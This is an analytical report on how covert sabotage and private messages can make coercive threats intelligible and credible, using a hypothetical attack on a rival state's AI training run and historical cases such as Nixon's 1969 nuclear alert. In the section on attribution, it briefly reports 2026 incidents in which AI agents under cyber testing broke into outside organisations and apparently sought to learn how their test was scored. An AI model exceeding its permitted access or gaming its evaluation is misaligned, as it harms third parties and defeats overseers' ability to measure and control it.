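# Secret coercive threats: how covert operations and private messages can make a demand understood and believed

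## What a coercive threat must tell its target

Coercion, in international politics, is the use of threats or limited harm to make another actor choose to do, stop or refrain from something. Governments often coerce openly, but sometimes they do it in secret. An envoy may carry a demand that neither side publishes, or an intelligence service may mount an operation that its government never admits, hoping the other side will understand the message. In *Covert Communication*, the political scientists Carson and Yarhi-Milo (2017) disputed the view, found in most research, that secrecy is a poor way to send such a message.

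In a hypothetical case, State B has begun a frontier training run, the large computation that produces or substantially improves one of the most capable AI models. State A disrupts the run without admitting it, and B loses some weeks of work. A wants B to stop, but B can restart the run next month. The case resembles those addressed by the 2025 proposal of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states would deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. The logic is older than AI and would also apply if B's project were a centrifuge hall.

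### Coercion, and sabotage that only buys time

A might have disrupted the run simply to make B lose those weeks. The economist Thomas Schelling called that kind of action brute force in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Brute force overcomes an opponent's strength, whereas coercion works on what he wants and fears, and succeeds only if he decides to give way. The same act can serve either purpose. In Schelling's example, soldiers who raided Comanche villages to make the Comanche behave were coercing them, while soldiers who hunted them down to get rid of them were using brute force, though the suffering might have looked much the same.

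Whether secrecy helps A depends on whether it wants to delay B or persuade B to stop. If A wants only delay, it does best when B never learns that anyone interfered, because a government that blames faulty hardware will not guard against a repeat. But if A wants B to stop, secrecy gets in the way, because B cannot give in to a demand it has not noticed. Analysts can confuse these aims, as they have with Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. Miguel Alberto Gomez's *Coercion and Cyberspace*, published by the Elcano Royal Institute, describes how Stuxnet gave operators false reports that all was well, and then counts it as a failure of coercion. That assumes the operation carried a demand. If its sponsors only wanted fewer working centrifuges, Iran's refusal to change course does not mean the operation failed.

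Coercion also requires that a bargain be possible. In Schelling's account, the target must find giving way less bad than the harm the coercer can threaten. If B's leaders think the run will decide whether their state survives, A may be unable to threaten anything they would consider worse than giving way.

A's demand is a case of compellence, which means getting a target to change what it is doing, whereas deterrence means getting it not to start. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of the same book, traced the practical difference to who has to move first. A deterrer draws a line and waits, indefinitely if deterrence works. A compeller has to act first and often has to keep up the pressure until the target complies, so it must choose pressure it can sustain for that long. A demand to stop an activity already under way can sound like deterrence, but Schelling thought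 it had much of the character of compellence, mainly because it raises the question of when the target must comply. Giving in to compellence is also harder to disguise. A state that abandons a training run halfway can't claim that it never meant to start one, so it has plainly yielded to anyone who knows of the threat.

### The five parts of the message

Before B can do what A wants, it has to know who is acting, what A demands and by when, and what will happen if it refuses and if it complies. A disrupted training run doesn't convey any of this on its own, whereas a well-drafted ultimatum does so in a few sentences.

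If A does not identify itself, B has to guess what caused the failure. Its engineers may blame a fault and restart the run. Its security service may suspect an employee or a third state, and B may then retaliate against that state or make concessions to it, neither of which helps A. Cyber operations do not identify their sender, as Gomez observes, and a government that does not know who is acting will also struggle to work out which of its activities the sender objects to.

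Even if B knew that A was responsible, B would still not know what to stop. A and B presumably have several disputes at once, and B might read the disruption as revenge for an earlier intrusion, pressure in a trade dispute or cover for a theft. Even if B guesses that A objects to the run, B may not know whether A wants an end to this run, every run above a certain size or the whole programme. Deterrent threats often make their limits clear, since a garrison's position shows what it will defend, but Schelling wrote that compellent threats tend to convey only a general direction. He allowed that the demand may be obvious when the activity is discrete, as with flights by U-2 spy planes, where the obvious demand is to stop them all. An AI programme looks more like support for insurgents, which outsiders find hard to define, observe and attribute to anyone.

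If a demand has no deadline, B can agree in principle and still finish the run. The deadline must also suit the demand, because B cannot meet one that comes too soon and can ignore one that is too far off. It is hard to set a deadline for stopping, because B never finishes complying. B can halt on Tuesday and start again in June. Schelling held that when compliance means not resuming something, the coercer needs a pledge, a hostage or a threat that it can renew. A must therefore keep the means to strike later, and B must know that A has kept them.

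A must also tell B what will happen if it refuses. The damage already done gives B no reason to stop, because obeying won't recover the lost weeks. Only the prospect of more damage can move it. If A says nothing about what comes next, B may conclude that A has used up its one opening. B may be right, because an attack meant to demonstrate A's power can also reduce it. Gomez points out that a state which demonstrates a cyber capability gives its target the chance to build defences, and that the discovery of Stuxnet would have alerted Iran to the spy network that helped deliver it.

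B also has to know what it gains by complying. If it expects A to strike again regardless, it may as well keep training. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that a coercer needs a believable promise of restraint as much as a believable threat. Military power strengthens the threat but weakens the promise, they argue, because a stronger coercer is more likely both to carry out its threat and to make further demands. A record of leaving compliant targets alone can make the promise more believable. In March 2018 they tested this on 1,028 Americans, who read about an imagined crisis in 2025 in which China demands that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers as the Senkakus. The researchers varied which side had military superiority in the region and whether China had kept an earlier territorial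 bargain with Vietnam. Respondents who read that China was stronger believed its threat more and its assurance less, and the effect on the threat was about twice as large. Those who read that China had kept its bargain believed the assurance more, found the threat no less credible, and were about 13% less willing to resist. The respondents were members of the public, not officials, and the study told them about China's record. A state that coerces in secret will struggle to build such a record, because few governments know what it demanded before or whether it kept its word.

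### Understood and believed

A message can contain all five parts and still fail. Carson and Yarhi-Milo call a message intelligible when the target can understand the sender's basic meaning, and credible when the target can believe it. For a secret threat to be intelligible, B must recognise that someone sent a message, who sent it and what it asks; for it to be credible, B must believe that A will do what the message says.

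A target can understand a threat without believing it, or the reverse. Suppose A's ambassador explicitly tells B's foreign minister that A disrupted the run and will do worse on 1 March unless B stops. B understands the threat but may think A is bluffing. Or suppose three runs fail in a row. B no longer doubts that somebody is able and willing to continue, but it does not know what would make the failures end.

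A threat can also fail because it never reaches its target. In May 1953 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, supposedly made a secret nuclear threat to force China into an armistice in Korea. One book counts the episode as a success, but in a review of it, *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, the political scientist Todd Sechser objects that there is no evidence the threat reached Chinese officials. Dulles spoke to the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, apparently hoping that he would pass it on, but Nehru denied having done so. Sechser adds that China conceded nothing it had not already agreed to.

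The difficulty is greater with covert operations, because they may not be meant to send a message. States act in secret to gain surprise, to save money or to do what they publicly condemn. In *Article Review 76*, her review of Carson and Yarhi-Milo, O'Rourke (2017) asks how, given these motives, a target can know that a covert intervention is a signal at all.

### Hidden acts and hidden words

This report distinguishes three kinds of secrecy. A covert operation hides its sponsor. The target sees the damage and may work out who caused it, but no government admits responsibility. *Cover Stories* (Joseph and Malis 2026) cites substantial research in which governments keep their denials plausible by avoiding direct evidence of their secret policies. A clandestine operation hides the event itself, as a wiretap does until it is discovered. A private threat is a message that the coercer delivers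 to the target's government but hides from publics and third states.

An operation cannot coerce anyone while it stays clandestine, because the target does not know there is anything to respond to. Covert operations and private threats might coerce a target, and a coercer can use either without the other.

| | Public message | Private message |
|---|---|---|
| **Acknowledged act** | A announces that it disrupted the run and demands in public that B stop. | A admits the disruption openly but gives its terms only to B's government. |
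| **Unacknowledged act** | A says nothing about the disruption, while its leaders call on B in speeches to stop. | A denies the disruption or stays silent in public, and tells B's government alone what it wants. |

President Kennedy announced the naval quarantine of Cuba in an address to the nation in October 1962, so the act was acknowledged and the message was public. The opposite corner of the table covers two situations. In the first, called private acknowledgement, A admits the disruption to B's government but denies everything in public. In the second, A delivers its demand but denies the disruption even in private, so B has to connect the two itself. In the invented case, A has done neither so far, and the only message is what B infers from the failure of its run.

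### The classic doubt about secret threats

Why should B believe a threat that nobody else has heard? The traditional answer is that it should not, and the argument has three premises:

1. A target believes a threat when backing down would cost the coercer dearly.
2. Publicity is what makes backing down costly.
3. Secrecy removes the publicity.

So targets should not believe secret threats.

The first premise owes most to Schelling. A government cannot make a threat believable just by announcing that it will fight, since the other side expects it to have second thoughts when the moment comes. It has to put itself in a position where it cannot back down, or where backing down would do it too much harm. His stock example is an army that burns the bridge behind it. Sechser explains that anyone would make a threat that involved no loss or risk, so the loss or risk deters those who don't mean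 it.

The second premise comes from James Fearon. Fearon (1994), *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a war of attrition in which either leader can attack, back down or escalate at any point. A leader who backs down incurs audience costs, the penalty that the public or other domestic groups impose for retreating, which grows the longer the public confrontation has lasted. In the canonical version, as *Accountability of Politicians in International Crises and the Nature of Audience Cost* describes it, leaders foresee this penalty, so only those who place a high value on fighting start a crisis. The target therefore learns something from the fact that a crisis has begun. Fearon inferred that democracies should be able to signal more credibly than authoritarian states because their domestic audiences are stronger.

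This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the mechanism. Suppose A's leader loses 6 if B finishes the run, and 7 in total if he orders a second, heavier disruption. If he has made no threat, he would let B finish. If he has threatened B publicly, backing down would add a loss of 5 at home, for a total of 11, so he would rather carry out the threat and lose 7. A more timid leader, who would lose 20 from the second disruption, would back down and lose 11. Neither leader knows how badly B wants the run, but suppose each sees a 30% chance that B will give way, in which case he loses nothing. The expected loss from threatening is then 4.9 (0.7 × 7) for the first leader and 7.7 (0.7 × 11) for the second, compared with 6 for keeping quiet. Only the first leader would make the threat, so B can tell the two apart.

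Without publicity, a leader who retreats loses 6 whether or not anyone made a threat. Both leaders can therefore make a threat without penalty, and neither would carry it out, so B has good reason to ignore it.

It is uncertain whether real leaders signal by running up ever greater costs. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, discuss an earlier study by Michael Tomz that fits badly with this model. Tomz found larger audience costs when a country backs down after fighting has begun, but no evidence that a president can raise them beforehand. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, goes further. Drawing mainly on Cold War crises, he argues that states avoid tying their hands because they want to stay free to avoid the wrong war. If he is right, public threats lose part of their supposed advantage, but that does not make private threats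 believable, and both may simply be weak.

Those who think secret threats can work reject different premises. Carson and Yarhi-Milo reject the second premise, arguing that a hidden operation carries its own costs and risks. Fearon (1997) had left room for this in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, which discusses both tying hands through audience costs and sinking costs. Sinking costs means paying in advance, for instance to mobilise troops. According to Slantchev, military actions do both at once, so retreat can be costly even without a public audience.

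Theorists of private diplomacy mostly dispute the first premise. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Robert Trager considers a message that Germany sent Russia through diplomatic channels. The message put no reputation at risk at home, carried no explicit cost and was too noncommittal to put Germany's reputation abroad at risk, so on the standard view Russia had little reason to heed it. Cebul and colleagues summarise Anne Sartori's argument that states value a reputation for honesty in diplomacy. This bears on the second premise, because the audience that matters may then be other governments. The third premise holds only while the secret is kept, so a leader whose operation may leak must still consider how the public would react.

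## Recognising an unexplained disruption as a message

A government can decide whether to believe a threat only once it knows it has received one. If A sabotages B's training run to send a message, B's government has to recognise that the failure was deliberate, identify who caused it and infer what that state wants. Engineers may prove sabotage without knowing who did it, and an informer in A's capital may name the culprit without knowing the purpose.

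### Telling sabotage from an ordinary fault

Large training runs often break down. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 model, on 16,384 graphics processors, stopped 466 times in 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of those stops. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and Meta attributed roughly 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. These figures are two years old and describe one company's equipment, but a larger cluster has more parts that can fail.

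If A stopped B's run for an afternoon, B would have little reason to single out that stoppage. B would at least investigate a failure that set the run back by weeks, since Meta's staff had to intervene substantially only three times in the 54 days, with automatic systems handling the rest. But the investigators would start with hardware, code and data, which have presumably caused nearly all their earlier problems.

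Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change an earlier belief, helps to show what B is up against. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose B's security service starts by putting the probability of sabotage at 1%. It then looks at the pattern of failures and judges that such a pattern would appear with probability 0.5 if somebody were sabotaging the run, and with probability 0.05 if ordinary faults were to blame. The new probability of sabotage is

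(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.005 / 0.0545 ≈ 9%.

Although the pattern is ten times more likely under sabotage than under ordinary faults, B should still put the chance of sabotage at only one in eleven, because it began by thinking sabotage very rare. A government is unlikely to halt a major programme on those odds.

Now suppose B's government receives a private message that correctly predicts the next disruption. B judges the probability of receiving such a message to be 0.9 if there is sabotage and 0.02 if there is none, since a hoaxer might make a lucky guess. Starting from 9%, the same calculation gives about 82%. The message has moved B much further than the pattern of failures did. (The sum assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent once the cause is fixed. That is a simplification, because a hoaxer who has heard about the earlier failures is more likely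 to write in.)

The prediction also has to be narrow. On Meta's figures, a message predicting only that the run would fail again within the week would come true whoever wrote it, so B would learn almost nothing from it.

B's starting belief matters as much as the evidence does. The following table repeats the calculation for three different starting points.

| Initial probability of sabotage | After the pattern of failures | After the correct private prediction |
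|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 31% |
| 1% | 9% | 82% |
| 10% | 53% | 98% |

A government on good terms with its neighbours might begin near the top row and remain doubtful even after the prediction. If A had complained about the run for months, B might begin in the bottom row and suspect sabotage from the failures alone. Statements made before an operation can therefore help explain it, but they also make false alarms more likely. A government that acted on a 53% probability would wrongly blame a rival for its own broken hardware nearly half the time.

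### Working out who did it

Even if B is sure of sabotage, it may have several suspects. A private message helps only if B can tell who wrote it, and a third state that wants A and B to quarrel has a motive to forge one. Without a message, B has to rely on forensic evidence and its own spies.

After events in 2026, another possible explanation for an intrusion is that no government ordered it. In July, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their cyber skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were the likely attackers. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and thought the main aim of the attack was to learn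 how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anadolu Agency reported, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April.

No government was making a demand through these intrusions, but a victim that traced one to a laboratory in a rival state might well have thought otherwise. B therefore can't conclude that A's government ordered an intrusion just because B traces it to a company on A's territory. A's denial might be true, and A's government might not know yet what the company's agents had done. If A did order the intrusion, it now has a more believable excuse, but if it wants B to understand a demand, it also has to keep B from settling on one more wrong explanation.

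### Guessing what the sender wants

Even if B were certain that A was responsible, it would not know how much A wants it to give up. A would have had reason to disrupt the run whether it objected to this run alone or to the whole programme. The disruption is equally probable under each demand, so by Bayes' rule it should not change B's view of what A wants. Repeating the disruption does not help if the repetition is also equally probable under each demand. B would learn something if A disrupted only runs above a certain size, but it would need to watch several runs to work out the rule.

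Carson and Yarhi-Milo are more hopeful about what a target can work out. In a passage that O'Rourke quotes, they hold that states "share a basic communicative grammar regarding activity in the covert realm". They picture covert operations as a "backstage" where governments can send messages to chosen outsiders, and they test the idea on American and Soviet interventions in Angola and Afghanistan during the Cold War. Such a grammar might work in a proxy war, where each side knows whom the other supports and has an idea of what weapons are arriving. If one side moved from supplying rifles to supplying anti-aircraft missiles, the other would probably take this as a decision to escalate. Adrian Hänni writes in *Intelligence and strategic communication* that intelligence services sometimes send strategic messages through covert action, and that scholars have only recently begun to acknowledge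 this.

O'Rourke finds the argument persuasive on the whole, but she doubts that the grammar can express very much. In Carson and Yarhi-Milo's framework, a covert intervention may show that a state is determined to hold its ground in one country, that it would do the same in crises elsewhere, or that it means to expel its rival from a whole region. O'Rourke asks how the rival can tell which. She also finds the case studies circular at times, because the main message of the intervention seems to be that the state was willing to intervene covertly in that dispute. She asks whether a covert operation can convey that its sponsor is ready to take some other action that isn't covert. A has the same problem, since disrupting one run shows B only that A was willing to disrupt one run.

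O'Rourke asked a more basic question about how a target knows that an operation is a signal at all, since states have other reasons to act in secret. Carson and Yarhi-Milo accept that not every covert operation is meant as a signal. Their grammar is most plausible where two governments have watched each other for years while competing over one country, because each has a fair idea of what the other wants before any operation begins. A and B have no comparable history of sabotaging AI projects, which makes it harder for B to tell a warning from an attempt to buy time.

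### The secret nuclear alert of October 1969

In October 1969 the Nixon administration tried to send the Soviet leadership a message of this kind by secretly raising the readiness of its nuclear forces around the world. The Soviets could tell who was responsible, because only the United States flew B-52s. They just needed to notice the unusual activity and work out what it was about.

President Nixon wanted the Soviet Union to make North Vietnam more cooperative in the Paris peace talks. He believed in what he called the "madman theory", that adversaries would give way if they thought him capable of extreme force. He had been issuing warnings for months. In July he asked an intermediary, Jean Sainteny, to tell Hanoi that he would resort to "measures of great consequence and force" if there was no solution by 1 November, according to a document in the National Security Archive's *The Movement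 and the "Madman"* (2023). *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (Burr and Kimball, 2002) describes another warning in September, when Nixon telephoned by arrangement while Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, was meeting the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Nixon wanted Dobrynin to know that the train had left the station. Nixon had plans to bomb and mine North Vietnam in November, but he dropped them, partly because he feared the antiwar movement, and ordered the alert instead.

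The operation, which the Pentagon called the Joint Chiefs of Staff Readiness Test, ran from 13 to 30 October. Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, stopped flying and put more aircraft on ground alert. It resumed flights on 18 October and halted them again a week later. From 27 October it sent up B-52s carrying nuclear weapons. Eighteen took off on the first morning, according to the historian Jeremi Suri in *Richard Nixon's Secret Plan to Bring Peace to Vietnam*. The bombers circled over Alaska for 18 hours at a stretch. Some units kept radio silence. The navy received orders to keep as many missile submarines as possible at sea, moved ships into the Gulf of Aden and the Sea of Japan, and shadowed a Soviet merchant ship bound for the North Vietnamese port of Haiphong.

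The planners had to attract Soviet attention without causing alarm. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, assured Nixon in a memorandum of 11 October that the actions would be "discernible to the Soviets, but not threatening" (Defense Department, *Test of U.S. Military Readiness*, 1969). General Earle Wheeler proposed phasing in further measures so that the Soviets would receive increasingly strong signals (*Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff*, 1969). The formal alert level stayed the same. The American public was not supposed to notice, and if the story leaked, press officers could say only that they did not comment on readiness tests.

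These precautions reduced the danger, but they also made the alert look more like an exercise. A real exercise, an annual rehearsal of nuclear command procedures called High Heels, was due at the same time. Laird wanted to postpone the alert because of the overlap, but Kissinger refused. An official at the Defense Intelligence Agency worried that the Soviets might intercept an exercise message about using nuclear weapons, connect it with the real movements of American forces and conclude that an attack was coming. Laird responded by limiting High Heels to officials in the Washington area.

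The CIA's *Possible Communist Reactions to US Military Readiness Tests*, written on 27 October 1969, reviewed how the other side had behaved during the tests. It found few military movements unusual enough to count as possible responses, and only one, which censors have blacked out, seemed clearly related to the tests. Even that one might have been a reaction to something more specific, such as a naval operation in the Sea of Japan, tension in the Middle East or the High Heels exercise. The Soviet Union had not put its forces on general alert, and the CIA saw no sign of the American alert in the Soviet press or in diplomacy. The review does not cover reactions to the armed B-52 flights, which began only on the day it was written.

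The CIA's assessment of one naval movement shows how a government can notice a signal and still misread it. On 21 October two Soviet missile ships in the Red Sea turned round and headed out towards Somalia. The CIA thought they were probably reacting in part to three American ships in the area. But an assassin had killed the Somali president on 15 October and a coup had followed on the 21st, and the CIA judged that the Soviets might have thought the American ships had come because of that crisis. The Joint Chiefs had learned that the Soviet navy had noticed the American ships in the Gulf of Aden, and they recommended continuing the naval exercise.

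Historians have found no Soviet document or memoir that mentions the alert. According to the National Security Archive, it is unknown whether the Soviets connected the alert with Vietnam, but the alert changed neither Moscow's policy on the war nor Hanoi's position in Paris. Burr and Kimball (2022), in *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*, suggest that Moscow may have found it pointless or not credible because the two countries were not in a crisis. Sagan and Suri (2003), in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, call it ineffective and dangerous. The alert failed to produce the result Nixon wanted, but without Soviet evidence nobody can say whether Soviet leaders missed the message, misread it, or understood it and were unimpressed.

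Kissinger could not tell how the message was being received either. On 17 October he hoped that Dobrynin's request for a meeting with Nixon was a breakthrough on Vietnam. Notes to Wheeler's memorandum record two telephone calls Kissinger made on 20 October. At 11:10 a.m. he told Governor Nelson Rockefeller that the operation was producing "little twitches" and had a 30% chance of success. At 12:30 p.m. he told another friend that the chance was 10%.

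Even the officers who carried out the alert did not know its purpose. On 6 November Wheeler complained to Laird that he could hardly measure its success without knowing its objectives, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (2011). State Department historians with full access to the classified record later reported that they could not explain the alert definitively. Besides the Vietnam explanation, they considered the possibility that Nixon wanted to deter the Soviet Union from a nuclear strike on China, with which it had a border dispute.

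The evidence for Vietnam looks stronger. On 17 October Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, wrote in his diary that Kissinger had told him of signals going round the world to "jar" the Soviets and the North Vietnamese. A planning paper also tied the readiness measures to 1 November, the date in Nixon's warning to Hanoi. But Moscow had neither document. Some Strategic Air Command officers did guess at the time, without being told, that the alert had to do with Vietnam, which gives the idea of a shared grammar some support. Besides the subject, however, Moscow would have had to work out that it was supposed to put pressure on Hanoi, and how much pressure would be enough.

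The alert that the Soviets could observe also differed somewhat from the one the White House had ordered. A summary of *The Madman Nuclear Alert* describes commanders and officials who fought the president's orders, ignored them or carried them out only in part, and others who applied them more vigorously than required, depending on what suited their own organisations. A Soviet analyst who looked for a message in the choice of ships or airfields might have been studying choices that commanders had made for their own convenience.

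An earlier ruse that year alarmed two Senate investigators but, according to the National Security Archive, did not intimidate Hanoi. From the spring, at Nixon's order, the navy practised laying mines in the Philippines so that Hanoi would expect a blockade of Haiphong. In August Walter Pincus and Norman Paul, investigators for a Senate subcommittee, learned that the navy had shipped 1,000 mines to its base at Subic Bay. An officer told Paul that his pilots were practising how to drop them. The two men remembered that during the 1968 campaign Nixon had talked about mining North Vietnamese ports, and they reported their fear of escalation to the Senate. They could connect what they saw with public statements and question people on the spot.

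The comparison with sabotage is limited because an alert destroys nothing. The Soviets could disregard it without immediate harm, whereas B can't disregard a ruined training run. B is therefore more likely to notice, but has a harder time identifying the sender. The 1969 case is discouraging for A's chances of making its demand understood. Nixon and Kissinger had given both Moscow and Hanoi spoken warnings about Vietnam shortly before the alert, which is more than A has done, and there is still no sign that Moscow understood what the alert was meant to make it do.

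### Leaving the demand vague on purpose

In *Fighting Shadows in the Dark*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Hodgson, Ma and colleagues (2019) found that states using cyber operations to coerce often deny responsibility and issue no clear demand, although theories of coercion suggest they would make an explicit threat. They used public sources to assess whether Russia, China, Iran and North Korea had practised cyber coercion, and judged that Russia and North Korea were more likely to have done so than China and Iran.

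This finding could mean that coercion works with less clarity than theorists suppose, or that some of these operations were never coercion. Pavel Karasev, of Moscow State University, raised the second possibility in a sceptical reply to the study, noting that a cyber operation may come with no clear signal of a threat or of the behaviour its sponsor expects. If there is no demand on record, researchers have to infer the purpose from the target, the timing and relations between the two countries, roughly as B's analysts do. Researchers may therefore see coercion where a government wanted revenge or disorder. Successes are also hard to count, because researchers can't check whether a target complied with an unknown demand.

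Troitskiy (2026), in *Tacit Coercion and Its Dilemmas*, argues that the ambiguity can be deliberate and useful. He uses the term tacit coercion for covert, deniable attacks, short of war, that signal to an adversary that it should discreetly change its behaviour. His examples are Russian cyber operations and the damage to undersea cables in the Baltic, which he attributes to Russian sabotage. On his account, Russia communicates what it wants through the attacks and the implied risk of worse, while its official denials keep the confrontation from becoming open conflict. A target can give in inconspicuously because it was never publicly threatened. He also describes a dilemma for Western governments, which may play down such incidents in public while privately recognising the pattern, but risk making the attacks seem normal and encouraging more of them if they do so too often.

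Troitskiy's argument is a good answer to one difficulty with compellence, the humiliation of visibly backing down. It applies surprisingly well to a training run. Large runs fail so often that B could abandon one and blame the hardware, and few outsiders could contradict it.

However, his account works only if the target already has a good idea of what the coercer wants. Western governments already know that Russia objects to their support for Ukraine. When a cable is damaged, they may be unsure who cut it (ships' anchors also break cables by accident), but if they conclude that Russia did, they can reasonably guess why. Unless A has made its objection known, B lacks that knowledge and could quietly give up the wrong thing. If B shrank its next run when A wanted the whole programme ended, A might mistake the concession for defiance and strike again.

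## Why a hidden operation can show resolve

Suppose B works out that A sabotaged its training run and wants B to stop. B then has to judge whether A will continue the sabotage if B refuses. Carson and Yarhi-Milo argue that a covert operation can show resolve because it uses its sponsor's resources and exposes the sponsor to danger, and the target can often see this even when the public can't. They are responding to the traditional view that if A denies the sabotage, B has little to go on, because A can abandon the campaign without anyone seeing it retreat.

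### Who sees a covert operation

Governments rarely hide a covert operation from everyone. Carson and Yarhi-Milo argue that the sponsor's strategic adversaries and local allies tend to notice it. A guerrilla commander knows who is sending his rifles, and the army fighting him can learn from informers and captured weapons. Carson said in an interview with E-International Relations, *Austin Carson* (2019), that a rival can see covert activity that the public at home usually can't. In late 1951 and early 1952, for instance, American intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviet Union was secretly fighting an air war over North Korea. The CIA estimated that up to 30,000 Russians were taking part in the war, according to Winter-Levy's *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (2019).

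Intelligence services usually treat such partial visibility as a nuisance, but Hänni explains that they can also use it to send a message. He adds the public and the sponsor's own side to Carson and Yarhi-Milo's list of audiences. The KGB, for example, killed Soviet defectors mainly to warn other officers against following them.

### What the sponsor puts at stake

Carson and Yarhi-Milo identify three ways in which a covert operation can show resolve.

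The simplest way a hidden operation can show resolve is through sunk costs. A sponsor that ships weapons or spends years placing an agent can't get the money or time back, whatever the target decides. A government that cared little about the outcome would have used them elsewhere.

The second is the risk of counter-escalation, meaning that the adversary may hit back and the conflict may grow. In a 2017 essay for the political science site Good Authority, Carson cites Israel's covert strike on a suspected Syrian nuclear site in 2007. He argues that Israel showed how much it wanted to stop the project by accepting a considerably higher risk of war. Because Israel didn't boast about the strike, Syria could still hold back without losing face.

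The third is domestic political risk. If a leader faces strong opposition at home and intervenes secretly anyway, foreign governments can see that he is more hawkish than his political rivals and more willing to take risks. If the public found out, it would punish him for having acted at all, whereas the audience costs in Fearon's model come from backing down. Accepting the risk of exposure therefore shows that he cared enough to start, but the risk doesn't commit him to continuing and may give him a reason to stop.

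*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* points out that most research on costly signals builds on Fearon's distinction between sinking costs and tying hands. Counter-escalation doesn't fit neatly into either category. A leader who sinks costs is certain to bear them, while one who ties his hands loses nothing unless the other side challenges him. A leader who risks escalation suffers only if he is unlucky, but he runs that risk as soon as he acts.

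### When the cost tells B something

An operation can be expensive and still prove nothing, if a government that was bluffing would have paid the same price. Suppose A's leader is one of two types. A resolved leader will keep sabotaging B's runs until B stops, and an unresolved one will give up after the first attempt. Each gains something if the first operation convinces B that he is resolved. B can tell them apart if the expected cost of the operation is more than the unresolved leader would gain by imitation and no more than the resolved leader would gain:

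unresolved leader's gain < expected cost ≤ resolved leader's gain

Say the gains are 12 and 40. These numbers, like those that follow, are invented. The operation has a sunk cost of 10 and carries a 5% risk of an escalation that would cost A 200. The expected cost is

10 + (0.05 × 200) = 20.

The resolved leader will accept a loss of 20 to gain 40, but the unresolved leader won't accept a loss of 20 to gain 12, so B can infer from the operation that A's leader is resolved. In this example, the sunk cost of 10 would not reveal this without the added danger, since both leaders would accept a loss of 10.

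The next table varies that danger.

| Risk of escalation | Expected cost | Who would launch the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 11 | Both leaders |
| 5% | 20 | Only the resolved leader |
| 20% | 50 | Neither leader |

The operation shows resolve only if the risk of escalation is above 1% and no higher than 15%. A government that wants its secret threat believed therefore has to run a real risk of the escalation that secrecy is often meant to prevent.

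The condition also assumes that B knows roughly what A has spent and risked. B can make a fair guess at the cost of a shipment of missiles, but it will have much more trouble judging how much work went into a piece of malicious code, which may have taken a team two years or a lucky engineer an afternoon.

The figures of 12 and 40 include only what A's leader gains from being believed, but sabotage also delays B's programme, which A may value for its own sake. If the delay is worth 15 to both leaders, the unresolved leader now stands to gain 27, more than the 20 he loses by carrying out the operation. B then learns little about A's resolve, because either leader would go ahead. An operation that is more useful as sabotage is therefore weaker evidence of resolve, unless A's losses from carrying it out rise too.

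### Angola, Afghanistan and Cambodia

Carson and Yarhi-Milo studied Angola and Afghanistan using process tracing, which follows a decision step by step through the record to see whether the proposed cause was at work. They used recently declassified documents to examine what the sponsors intended and what observers inferred. They report that adversaries and local partners noticed the interventions and drew conclusions about the sponsor's resolve. They concluded that secret programmes of lethal aid credibly signalled resolve through all three mechanisms.

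Several movements were fighting for power in Angola as Portuguese rule ended in 1975. The Soviet Union and Cuba backed one, the MPLA, and the Ford administration secretly supported its opponents. Africa Is a Country's *Henry Kissinger's Angola* (2023) presents the American operation as almost entirely about reputation. South Vietnam had collapsed in April, and Kissinger, the secretary of state, wanted to make up for it with a display of resolve. He went ahead against his aides' advice, even though, by this account, Moscow had sent the MPLA very little aid. He did not argue that American economic interests were under threat.

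That motive fits the theory, but it is less clear that the superpowers understood each other. Time reported during the war that Kissinger had called Soviet activity in Angola a threat to détente because the country lay so far outside Moscow's usual interests. The Russians claimed to be surprised that the United States cared about a country so far from its own borders. Time also thought the Russians had started earlier and committed more, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Moscow showed restraint. Small Wars Journal (2025) goes further and blames the escalation on unintentional signals and misunderstanding between two governments that did not think Angola particularly important.

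These accounts don't refute Carson and Yarhi-Milo's claim that observers drew inferences about resolve, since those inferences could have been wrong. If Moscow had concluded from the 1975 operation that Washington would keep fighting for Angola, it would soon have been proved wrong. In 1976, Congress prohibited even covert paramilitary involvement in the country (Federation of American Scientists 2016). The ban was an instance of the domestic risk in the third mechanism. Ford and Kissinger may well have shown their own resolve by acting despite opposition, but they couldn't show that Congress would let them continue. B could likewise be right about the resolve of A's leader and still misjudge whether A will persist.

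The United States stated its objections more explicitly in the case of Afghanistan. After the Soviet invasion of December 1979, the Carter administration protested in public and secretly supplied arms to the Afghan resistance. According to Carson's essay for Good Authority, the arms programme was intended to show Moscow that the United States was resolved to punish its aggression. The public protests made Washington's objection clear, so Soviet leaders could read the weapons as evidence of how much it cared. Even so, Soviet troops stayed until 1989. A target may accept that its opponent is resolved and still decide that its own aims justify the losses.

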